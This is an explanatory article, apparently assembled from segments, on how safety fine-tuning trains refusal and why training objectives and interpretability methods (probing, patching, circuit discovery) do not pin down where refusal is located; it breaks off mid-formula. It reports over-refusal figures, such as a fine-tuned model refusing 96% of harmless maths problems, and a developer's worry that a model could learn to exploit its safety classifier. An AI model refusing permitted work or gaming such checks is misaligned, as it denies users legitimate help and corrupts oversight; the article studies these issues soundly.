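# Why safety fine-tuning does not tell us where refusal is located inside a language model

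## How models are trained to refuse, and the parts they are made of

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, which produces a base model. Further training turns the base model into an assistant. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse, or decline, harmful requests, and it produces an aligned model. Declining a harmless request by mistake is called over-refusal. Safety fine-tuning trains the model to copy the right replies or rewards it for giving them, so a developer can see that a model refuses without knowing which parts of the network produce the refusal.

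*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both kinds of request. When asked for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin, Meta's aligned model Llama-3 8B Instruct replied that it could not create content defaming a president or anyone else, and offered to help with something different. Google's Gemma 7B IT was asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health and immediately began describing flexibility and strength.

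A base model continues the text it is given, so after a request it may answer, repeat the instruction, write nonsense or refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, reported that three base models, each given 100 harmful requests, refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the fine-tuned versions of the same models. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. These results contradict the assumption by Arditi and colleagues that refusal comes only from fine-tuning. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of harmful queries and measured refusal rates of 48% for the base model Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B.

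Some of this may come from chatbot text in the pretraining data. Recent pretraining data can contain transcripts of assistants refusing requests, and Qwen's developers deliberately mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2. But in *Base LLMs refuse too*, LLaMA 1 7B still refused about half of the harmful requests, even though its pretraining data predate ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, and often said it was unable to help. The framing of the prompt also matters a good deal. A commenter on the post found that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and 100% when the prompt opened with a line about a helpful and polite assistant.

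Fine-tuning also does not guarantee that a model will refuse much. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a released assistant model, complies with about 70% of harmful queries. The model's developers have not published its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety fine-tuning it had.

### Three ways to train refusal

Supervised fine-tuning is training by imitation. Developers collect prompts, pair each with the reply they want, and adjust the network until it finds those replies probable. For ordinary prompts the reply is a helpful answer; for harmful ones it is a refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, build the loss, the quantity that training makes small, from the tokens of the wanted reply. For one prompt and its reply it comes to

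$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \;-\; \dots \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens (words or fragments of words) of the target reply, and each $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the network gives to the next target token after the prompt and the tokens before it. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs. If a target reply begins "I cannot", and the network gives "I" a probability of 0.5 and then "cannot" a probability of 0.9, those two tokens add about 0.69 and 0.11 to the loss, and training pushes both numbers towards zero. Every term in the sum is the log-probability of an output token. Because $\theta$ covers all the network's weights and no term refers to a particular layer or neuron, the formula does not specify where in the network the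 change happens.

A small amount of refusal data can protect a model against most harmful prompts. Lu and colleagues trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instruction pairs and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models then withstood over 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest withstood 75%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. A model that has already had supervised fine-tuning writes two replies to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to many such choices, so that it gives a score $r_\phi(x,y)$ to any reply. They then adjust the language model to achieve

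$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities for replies drift from those of the reference model it started as, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early use of the method. *Constitutional AI* (2022) adds that the crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate rounds, and for harmlessness wrote prompts likely to draw out harmful replies. RLHF makes refusal more likely when the judges prefer the reply that declines. Developers still use reinforcement learning for safety. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a run on the small model Qwen3-4B. The team kept its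 own safety classifier out of the final evaluation, in case training had taught the model to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the invention of Rafailov and colleagues and does without the reward model. It needs only pairs of replies, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Write the gain of a reply, the change in its log-probability since training began, as $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The loss for one pair is then

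$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $\beta$ scales the difference between the two gains, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply's gain increases relative to the rejected reply's. For a harmful prompt, the preferred reply would be a refusal and the rejected one a compliant answer. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update.

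Developers commonly use several of these methods in sequence, and the later stages do not always make the model safer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 3 7B at its published training stages on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time. In the branch that produces the ordinary assistant, supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0%, DPO raised it, and the rate after reinforcement learning was 3.9%.

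The goal of safety training has also changed. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes replacing a yes-or-no judgement of the user's intent with "safe-completions", which trains the model to give the most helpful reply that OpenAI's safety policy allows. The right reply can then be a cautious partial answer, which makes refusals harder to count.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. Llama-3 8B Instruct has 32 of them. When it receives the request for the defamatory article, software first splits the text into tokens and sets them inside a chat template: fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends, and where the assistant's turn begins. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token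 position to which every layer adds its output. Arditi and colleagues write one layer, with some details left out, as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $l$.

The first step is attention, which moves information between positions. It can draw on positions 1 to $i$ and on nothing later. Several attention heads do this side by side in each layer, and each has its own weights for deciding which earlier tokens matter and what to copy from them. At the position of "article", for instance, a head could bring in information from "defamatory". The second step, the MLP block, transforms the vector at each position separately. In most current models it has the form that Yu and colleagues give:

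$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\phi(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\right]$$

Two weight matrices each expand the input $h$ into a longer list of numbers. The function $\phi$ turns one list into a set of gates, which are multiplied entry by entry ($\odot$) with the other list. A third matrix brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. Researchers often call each entry of the middle list a neuron. Yu and colleagues instead count every row of all three matrices as a neuron, so the number of "refusal neurons" in one study may not be comparable to the number in another.

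Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the attention heads and MLP blocks. This lets researchers remove or swap a single contribution to see what changes. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Llama-3 Instruct usually begins a refusal with the "I" of "I cannot".

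Many studies measure activations (the numbers passing through the network) at the template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. The network has access to the whole request at these tokens. Attention cannot draw on later tokens, so a measurement at the first word of the request would miss a later word such as "heroin". The template is also the same whatever the user asked, so if the activations there differ between a harmful and a harmless prompt, the request must be the cause.

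Base models complicate the comparison because they haven't been trained on a template. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B still worked with its aligned version's template. The base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the experimenters had to change the wording, and the base and aligned models no longer received exactly the same text.

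### Scoring refusal

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counted a reply as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere in it. They also used a measure that doesn't require generating a reply. They added up the probabilities of the tokens with which a given model tends to open its refusals, called the sum $P$, and computed $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is positive when the model is more likely than not to open with a refusal.

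Phrase matching can count a harmless reply as compliance and a harmful one as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues show a model, altered in their experiments, that was asked to prove the Earth is flat and instead explained that it is round. The reply was harmless but contained no stock refusal phrase. Another altered model began with "I cannot" but then outlined an illegal act. They therefore added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

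Language models now do much of this judging, and their instructions determine what counts as a refusal. The judge in *SORRY-Bench* (2024), trained on human labels, counts a reply as non-compliance even if it offers relevant material, as long as that material does not directly help with the request. This category is broader than explicit refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran two judge models on more than seven million replies. The figures for over-refusal were stable, but the two models' judgments of harmful compliance differed substantially.

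Human reading is slower but more exact. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, inspected every answer themselves and counted a refusal only when the model explicitly rejected the request because of its harmful or unethical implications. This kept their samples small, with at most 30 prompts per condition in the main experiments.

A refusal rate on harmful prompts means little by itself, since a model that declined everything would score 100%. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 that complied with 86% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and fine-tuned it on refusals mixed with ordinary instructions. Compliance dropped to 1.4%, but the refusal rate on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 0% to 96%. They attribute this to the innocent wording in harmful training prompts, such as "Can you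 help me" or "create a video", which training also ties to refusal. When they instead mixed the refusals with 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones, the model refused 1% of the mathematics problems.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they answered toxic ones unsafely, and found almost no correlation between the two error rates ($r = -0.032$). On OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that look risky, Llama-3-8B refused about 11% of the harmless prompts and answered only 0.3% of the toxic ones unsafely. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused almost none of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to nearly 30% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both errors. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused about 41% of the harmless prompts and still answered almost 12% of the toxic ones unsafely.

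Within one line of models, though, refusing more harmful prompts can come with accepting fewer harmless ones. On the deliberately tricky prompts in *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32B Think model refused 25.6% of harmful prompts in version 3.0 and 71.7% in version 3.1, while the share of harmless prompts it accepted fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. Developers of the largest systems also report on both behaviors, as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra.

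A refusal in a commercial product may not come from the language model. Anthropic, for example, runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1, and these block some requests, including some benign ones. Experiments on the origin of refusal therefore need models whose weights and activations researchers can inspect.

Even there, a refusal rate describes only the model's output text. The model processes the request for the defamatory article through 32 layers of attention heads and MLP blocks before it produces the "I" of "I cannot". The refusal rate does not show which of these components turn the request into a refusal, or what each contributes.

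## What it means to say where refusal is located

A claim such as "refusal is located in layer 10" can mean at least four things:

- Safety fine-tuning changed the weights of layer 10.
- The activations in layer 10 carry information about whether a request is harmful.
- Refusal causally depends on layer 10, so the model refuses less when an experimenter disables it.
- Layer 10 belongs to a circuit, a connected set of components that together turn a harmful request into a refusal.

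A layer can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and researchers test each of them differently.

We can know the circuit without knowing how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm the network carries out, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) compares this with the life sciences, where researchers break a function into sub-functions and assign each to a part of the organism. When a model refuses the request for a defamatory article, one sub-function might be to combine "defamatory" with the name of a real person, and another to raise the probability of "I cannot".

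### A test for each claim

An experimenter can look for what training changed by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's and finding the largest differences. Developers usually train refusal together with ordinary replies, so a large difference may have nothing to do with refusal. A small difference may still matter a lot if later layers amplify its effect. A stricter test transplants weights from one model into another and checks whether refusal moves with them. Zong and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and note that the results show where a model stores safety-relevant information, but not how the model computes with that information.

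A probe tests whether information about harm can be read from a component's activations. The experimenter records the activations on harmful and harmless prompts, trains a simple classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the others. High accuracy does not mean that the rest of the network uses the information. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a model that takes images as well as text. In layers 18–20 of the part that processes images, the classes of input separated clearly along one direction, but steering along that direction left the refusal rate near its baseline of 84%. Steering in layers 7–10 moved the rate as low as 6% and as high as 96%.

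Showing that refusal causally depends on a component requires an intervention. In ablation, the experimenter overwrites the component's activation with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on some other prompt, and then checks whether the model still refuses. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching because it lets the experimenter choose which difference to study (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). To patch a component, one could run the model on the request for a defamatory article about a president and on a request for a factual article about the same president, then copy the component's activation from one run into the other.

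Let $m$ be a refusal score, such as the log-odds that the model opens with a refusal. For a component $c$, the effect of patching in each direction is

$$\text{denoising effect} = \frac{m(\text{harmless},\ c \leftarrow \text{harmful}) - m(\text{harmless})}{m(\text{harmful}) - m(\text{harmless})}$$

$$\text{noising effect} = \frac{m(\text{harmful}) - m(\text{harmful},\ c \leftarrow \text{harmless})}{m(\text{harmful}) - m(\text{harmless})}$$

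The arrow shows which run supplies the activation of $c$. Denoising tests sufficiency by measuring how much of the refusal the harmful prompt's activation produces in a run that would otherwise have none. Noising tests necessity by measuring how much refusal disappears when that activation is replaced. In both, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the whole difference between the prompts. Patching detects only components that behave differently on the two prompts. In the example of the two articles, it would miss any component that responds to the word "president", no matter how much the refusal depends on that component.

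Circuit discovery extends patching to the connections between components. The procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) starts at the output and patches each incoming connection. It keeps the connections that noticeably change the score, then repeats the step for the components they come from. The experimenter then neutralises everything outside the resulting circuit $S$ and calculates its faithfulness:

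$$F(S) = \frac{m(S\text{ only}) - m(\text{corrupt})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupt})}$$

For refusal, the clean run is the normal one on a harmful prompt, and the corrupt run is a comparison in which the refusal is missing. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full effect. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, apply this formula to refusal and call a circuit faithful if it reaches 0.85. They also disable the circuit and leave the rest intact, which gives a matching measure of necessity:

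$$N(S) = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(S\text{ disabled})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupt})}$$

A circuit that transmits the effect of a steering vector need not be the one that produces refusal when nobody is steering the model.

Strong evidence that a behavior causally depends on part of a model can fit more than one circuit. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two directions in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT that produce refusals in different styles. At layer 20, interventions on the two directions had clearly different effects on the output. That result could mean the model has two separate refusal circuits, or two upstream classifiers that feed a later stage. The study repeated the interventions at other layers to distinguish these possibilities, and found that one direction had an effect from layer 9 onwards and the other only from layer 20.

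### An example with three components

Suppose that a model has two components, A and B, whose activations are each 3 when a request is harmful and 0 when it is harmless. A third component, C, comes later and acts as a gate. Its activation is 1 on every prompt, and it multiplies the sum of the other two:

$$\text{refusal score} = C \times (A + B)$$

The model refuses when the score is above 2. A harmful request scores 6 and a harmless one scores 0. Removing either A or B lowers the harmful request's score to 3, so the model still refuses. Removing both lowers it to 0, and the model no longer refuses. Removing C also lowers it to 0, although C holds no information about harm.

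| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the component's activation | perfect accuracy | perfect accuracy | chance |
| Harmful prompt, component set to zero | score 3, refuses | score 3, refuses | score 0, answers |
| Harmful prompt, value taken from a harmless one (noising) | score 3, refuses | score 3, refuses | score 6, refuses |
| Harmless prompt, value taken from a harmful one (denoising) | score 3, refuses | score 3, refuses | score 0, answers |

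An experimenter who sets one component at a time to zero and counts refusals would place refusal in C. One who trains probes or uses denoising would place it in A and B, and one who uses noising and counts refusals would not find it in any component.

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning can give different results for the same finished model, depending on what the base model already had. If the base model already had A and B, and fine-tuning raised C from 0 to 1, the comparison shows a change only in C. If C was always 1 and fine-tuning built A and B, the comparison shows changes in A and B instead.

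Circuit discovery can return A with C, B with C, or all three, depending on the order in which it tests the connections and how much loss it allows. It might also leave out C if the experimenter neutralises components by replacing their values with those from a harmless prompt, because C then stays at 1 and A and B alone have a faithfulness of 1. Their faithfulness is 0 if the experimenter uses zeros instead.

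Some of the trouble comes from counting refusals instead of measuring the score. Removing A halves the score, which a continuous measure would detect, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such measures for exploratory work. Replacing A and B with their averages can also hide their effect. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, each averages 1.5, so replacing both leaves a score of 3 and the model still refuses. If the threshold were 4 instead of 2, removing either A or B would end refusal, and denoising either one alone would no longer cause it. With a threshold of 2, A and B form what Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate, and with a threshold of 4 they form an AND gate. They show that denoising finds all the parts of an OR gate and noising finds all the parts of an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that fast linear approximations of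 patching effects miss OR connections entirely.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects A and B to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the bottle still shatters. Mueller recommends testing sets of components, and activating components as well as removing them. He also noted that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where separate contributions usually add up, so each one can still be detected.

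Researchers have since found close parallels to all three components in experiments on small language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values barely varied between questions. Like C, these neurons affected the answer without carrying any detectable information about which answer was right.

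Yavuz then used questions that take two steps to answer, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying in 12 neurons' activations from the first step often made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Across three models, copying all 12 together changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone, as A and B can. For refusal, *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that disabling ten attention heads across several layers of a Phi model reduced refusals from 33 out of 33 to 8, while the results for single heads were inconclusive.

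### Standards for a mechanistic account

Necessity and sufficiency are separate standards. In the example, C is necessary for refusal, but its activation from a harmful prompt is not sufficient to cause refusal. As long as C keeps its normal value, A's activation from a harmful prompt is sufficient, but A is not necessary. The circuit made up of A and C scores 3 out of 6, so its faithfulness is 0.5 when measured by score. When measured by refusals, its faithfulness is 1.

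*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) showed why a faithful circuit may still be incomplete. It traced how the small model GPT-2 completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But when the experimenters disabled all the heads they had found copying the name to the output, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They therefore proposed testing completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and the whole model, then checking that the two still behave alike. The circuit of A and C fails this test because, without A, it scores 0 while the whole model scores 3. The GPT-2 circuit passed when the experimenters removed random sets of heads, but a targeted search found sets for which the difference was as large as 87% of the original preference.

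Faithfulness scores also depend on how the experimenter neutralises the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes to the procedure often gave significantly different scores. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so their software reports several measures. A circuit can also outperform the model it came from. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 heads favoured the right answer by 0.89 on one task, against 0.55 for the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour.

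Specificity means that the intervention affects refusal in particular, and that intervening on other components of similar size would not have the same effect. If C also controlled the model's answers to arithmetic problems, removing it would end refusal, but we would learn little about refusal from the result. Experimenters can check specificity by testing unrelated tasks and by comparing the chosen components with random ones. Yavuz's first group of neurons passed the random comparison but held no question-specific content, so a useful third check is to replace the activations with those from other prompts of the same kind.

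A minimal circuit is one with no unnecessary parts, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes between a circuit that stops working if any single component is removed and the smallest circuit that works. Suppose a circuit has two extra components, one that adds to the score and one that subtracts the same amount. Removing either one changes the score, so each seems necessary, yet removing both changes nothing. Researchers also have to weigh a circuit's size against its faithfulness. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery, measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

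Uniqueness fails in the example because A with C and B with C both produce refusal. Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to detect when exactly one of two inputs was on. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They suggest that a unique explanation may not be needed just to predict or control a network. But anyone who claims that refusal is located in one place needs to rule out the alternatives, or at least say that they exist.

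### A warning from research on facts

Researchers faced the same questions earlier with factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts it could complete correctly.

They located the facts by causal tracing, a form of denoising. In one example, the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original activations of a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Separately, they edited the weights of one MLP block to make the model give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They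 scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

Edits did not generally work better at the layers with stronger tracing effects, as they should have if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues then tried editing tasks that resembled tracing more closely, but even in the best case, tracing explained only a further 3% of the variation.

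Hase and colleagues could edit facts at almost every layer they tried, including layers where causal tracing found little sign of the fact. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. In their view, causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact during processing, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. The success or failure of an edit therefore does not confirm or refute the tracing result.

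Wang and Veitch (2025) later strengthened the warning in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. When they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, 16 random heads did about as well as 16 chosen by probes. The chosen heads had seemed special because simple steering worked much better at them than at the random ones. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads and found five, none with high probe accuracy, where an edit worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

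Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, examined why models sometimes write a plus sign for a minus sign, or the reverse, in otherwise correct mathematics. In all five models they tested, the choice of sign usually became clear in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting a single direction from the activations reversed between 4% and 93% of the errors, depending on the model and task. Phi-4's errors were the hardest to reverse, although the location of the sign choice was as clear as in the other models. Phi-4 wrote the sign redundantly across about 15 layers, much as A and B both contribute to refusal in the example.

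The location that causal tracing finds for a fact can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting and editing facts, which was tried on GPT2-XL. Causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, one rewording moved the location from layer 18 to layer 14. These were individual cases, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs a thorough study. The layers tended to fall in the same region of the model, so the results cast more doubt on locating a fact at a single layer than on locating it within a broad range of layers.

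In another test, they edited the same model to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. Before the edit, words related to South Africa first appeared among the model's top ten candidates at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. The edit changed both the answer and how the model reached it.

### What this means for refusal

As with other behaviours, locating refusal is different from controlling it. In the models used in refusal studies, every layer adds to a residual stream, so a strong enough intervention could cause or prevent refusal far from the part of the model that normally determines whether it refuses. Wording probably matters too. An experiment that finds a refusal layer with one set of prompts should be repeated with paraphrases and other kinds of harmful request. Differences between prompt sets may partly explain why studies of refusal layers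 disagree. Seth and colleagues' software includes a related check, which repeats circuit discovery on different samples and measures how much the resulting circuits overlap.

The near-zero correlation may not carry over to refusal. Hase and colleagues studied short factual prompts in two older models. A fact links one subject to one answer, whereas a model gives a similar reply to many different requests when it refuses, so refusal may rely more on shared components. Researchers can also compare an aligned model with its base model, but they usually have no matching model that lacks a given fact learned in pretraining. Adding noise to a subject's name is also straightforward, but a harmful request may have no single word that makes it harmful.

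Direct evidence on refusal is mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. Steering worked better at layers where refusal was easier to read, with a correlation of 0.945. It changed nothing at layer 0, where a classifier was 65% accurate, but changed the model's behaviour at layer 13, where the classifier was 100% accurate. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studied models that send each token to only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. The experts that looked safety-related from this routing did not predict which steering directions would work. Both studies compare signs of refusal inside the model with the effects of steering, so neither repeats the test by Hase and colleagues, which would require tracing refusal for each harmful prompt separately and then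 checking whether changing the weights has the most effect at the traced layers.

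## Why the training objective leaves the mechanism open

Developers choose the training objective, so they know exactly what it is. If the objective determined the mechanism, they could work out where refusal is located without any probes or patching. The argument that they cannot do this runs as follows:

1. The loss depends only on the model's outputs.
2. Many internal arrangements produce the same outputs on the training data.
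3. These arrangements all have the same loss, so the loss does not choose among them.
4. Therefore a low loss, or a high refusal rate, does not show which arrangement a model has.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI alignment in general. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well, a problem known as underspecification. Some of these settings solve the task in different ways and so behave differently on new inputs. The paper concludes that standard testing alone cannot assure us that a widely used system is safe.

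### An example with two signals

Suppose a network computes two signals from each prompt. The signal $h_1$ is 1 when the request is harmful in meaning, and $h_2$ is 1 when it contains wording typical of harmful requests, such as "kill" or "steal". Otherwise they are 0. The network combines them into a refusal score:

$$s = a\,h_1 + b\,h_2, \qquad P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(s - 2)$$

It therefore refuses more often than not when the score is above 2. In the training data, every harmful prompt has both signals and every ordinary prompt has neither. Here are the scores for three settings of $a$ and $b$:

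| Prompt | $a=6,\ b=0$ | $a=0,\ b=6$ | $a=3,\ b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompt (both signals) | 6, refuses | 6, refuses | 6, refuses |
| Ordinary training prompt (neither signal) | 0, answers | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| New harmful prompt in mild wording ($h_1$ only) | 6, refuses | 0, answers | 3, refuses |
| New harmless prompt in alarming wording ($h_2$ only) | 0, answers | 6, refuses | 3, refuses |

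The loss is $-\log\sigma(4) \approx 0.018$ on each harmful training prompt and $-\log\sigma(2) \approx 0.127$ on each ordinary one, whichever setting the network has. With a million more prompts of the same two kinds, the settings would still have equal loss.

Different training data could favour one setting of $b$ over the others. If developers add harmless prompts with alarming wording and train the model to answer them, the loss on each is 0.127 for $b=0$, 1.31 for $b=3$ and 4.02 for $b=6$, so training favours $b=0$. Xue and colleagues did something like this when they mixed in harmless requests derived from harmful ones.

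But even if we know that $a=6$ and $b=0$, we don't know where the network computes $6h_1$. One attention head in layer 10 might contribute all of it, or a head in layer 10 and another in layer 20 might contribute $3h_1$ each. These two networks give the same score on every prompt, so no training data or behavioural test can distinguish them. An experimenter would have to remove one of the heads.

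Real models also show the difference between meaning and wording. *Refuse without Refusal* describes a prompt as the sum of these two signals, which is a way of thinking about training rather than a claim about neurons. The paper compares two versions of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts. One version was trained to answer harmful prompts with a stock refusal and then a reason, and the other with only the reason. Both complied with 2% of the plainly harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. On harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the version trained with stock refusals complied with 39% and the other with 71%.

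The experimenters then checked which words in 79 of the harmless questions most affected the start of the reply. For the model trained with stock refusals, these were risky-sounding words in 48 questions and words that captured the question's meaning in 7. For the other model, they were words that captured the question's meaning in 78.

In a further test, they attached the stock refusal only to training prompts that contained one chosen keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting (a photo, for instance) fell from 88% to 72%. With any of the other four keywords, it stayed at 88% or above. The effect was less clear for questions about money, because compliance fell whichever keyword they used.

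Xue and colleagues found a related pattern in the activations. They deleted only the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts. In activation space, harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the remaining text than those it accepted were.

These experiments show that two models can refuse harmful requests equally often while relying on different features of the prompt. They do not match the example exactly, because the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B were trained on different replies and so minimised different losses.

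### Does the loss depend only on outputs?

The usual training methods leave open which mechanism inside the model produces refusal, because the formulas for imitation, RLHF and DPO score only the model's outputs. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, calculates a separate change for every weight, but it bases each change on how that weight affects the outputs.

Weight decay, a common addition to the training objective, depends directly on the weights. It shrinks them all slightly at each step, which favours solutions with small weights. In the example, $a^2+b^2$ is 18 for the setting (3, 3) and 36 for the other two, so weight decay would pull the network towards using both signals, even though it uses no information about harm or refusal.

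*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a more interesting exception, which adds an internal measurement of refusal to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta + \lambda\,(\tilde{s}^{+} - \tilde{s}^{-})\big)$$

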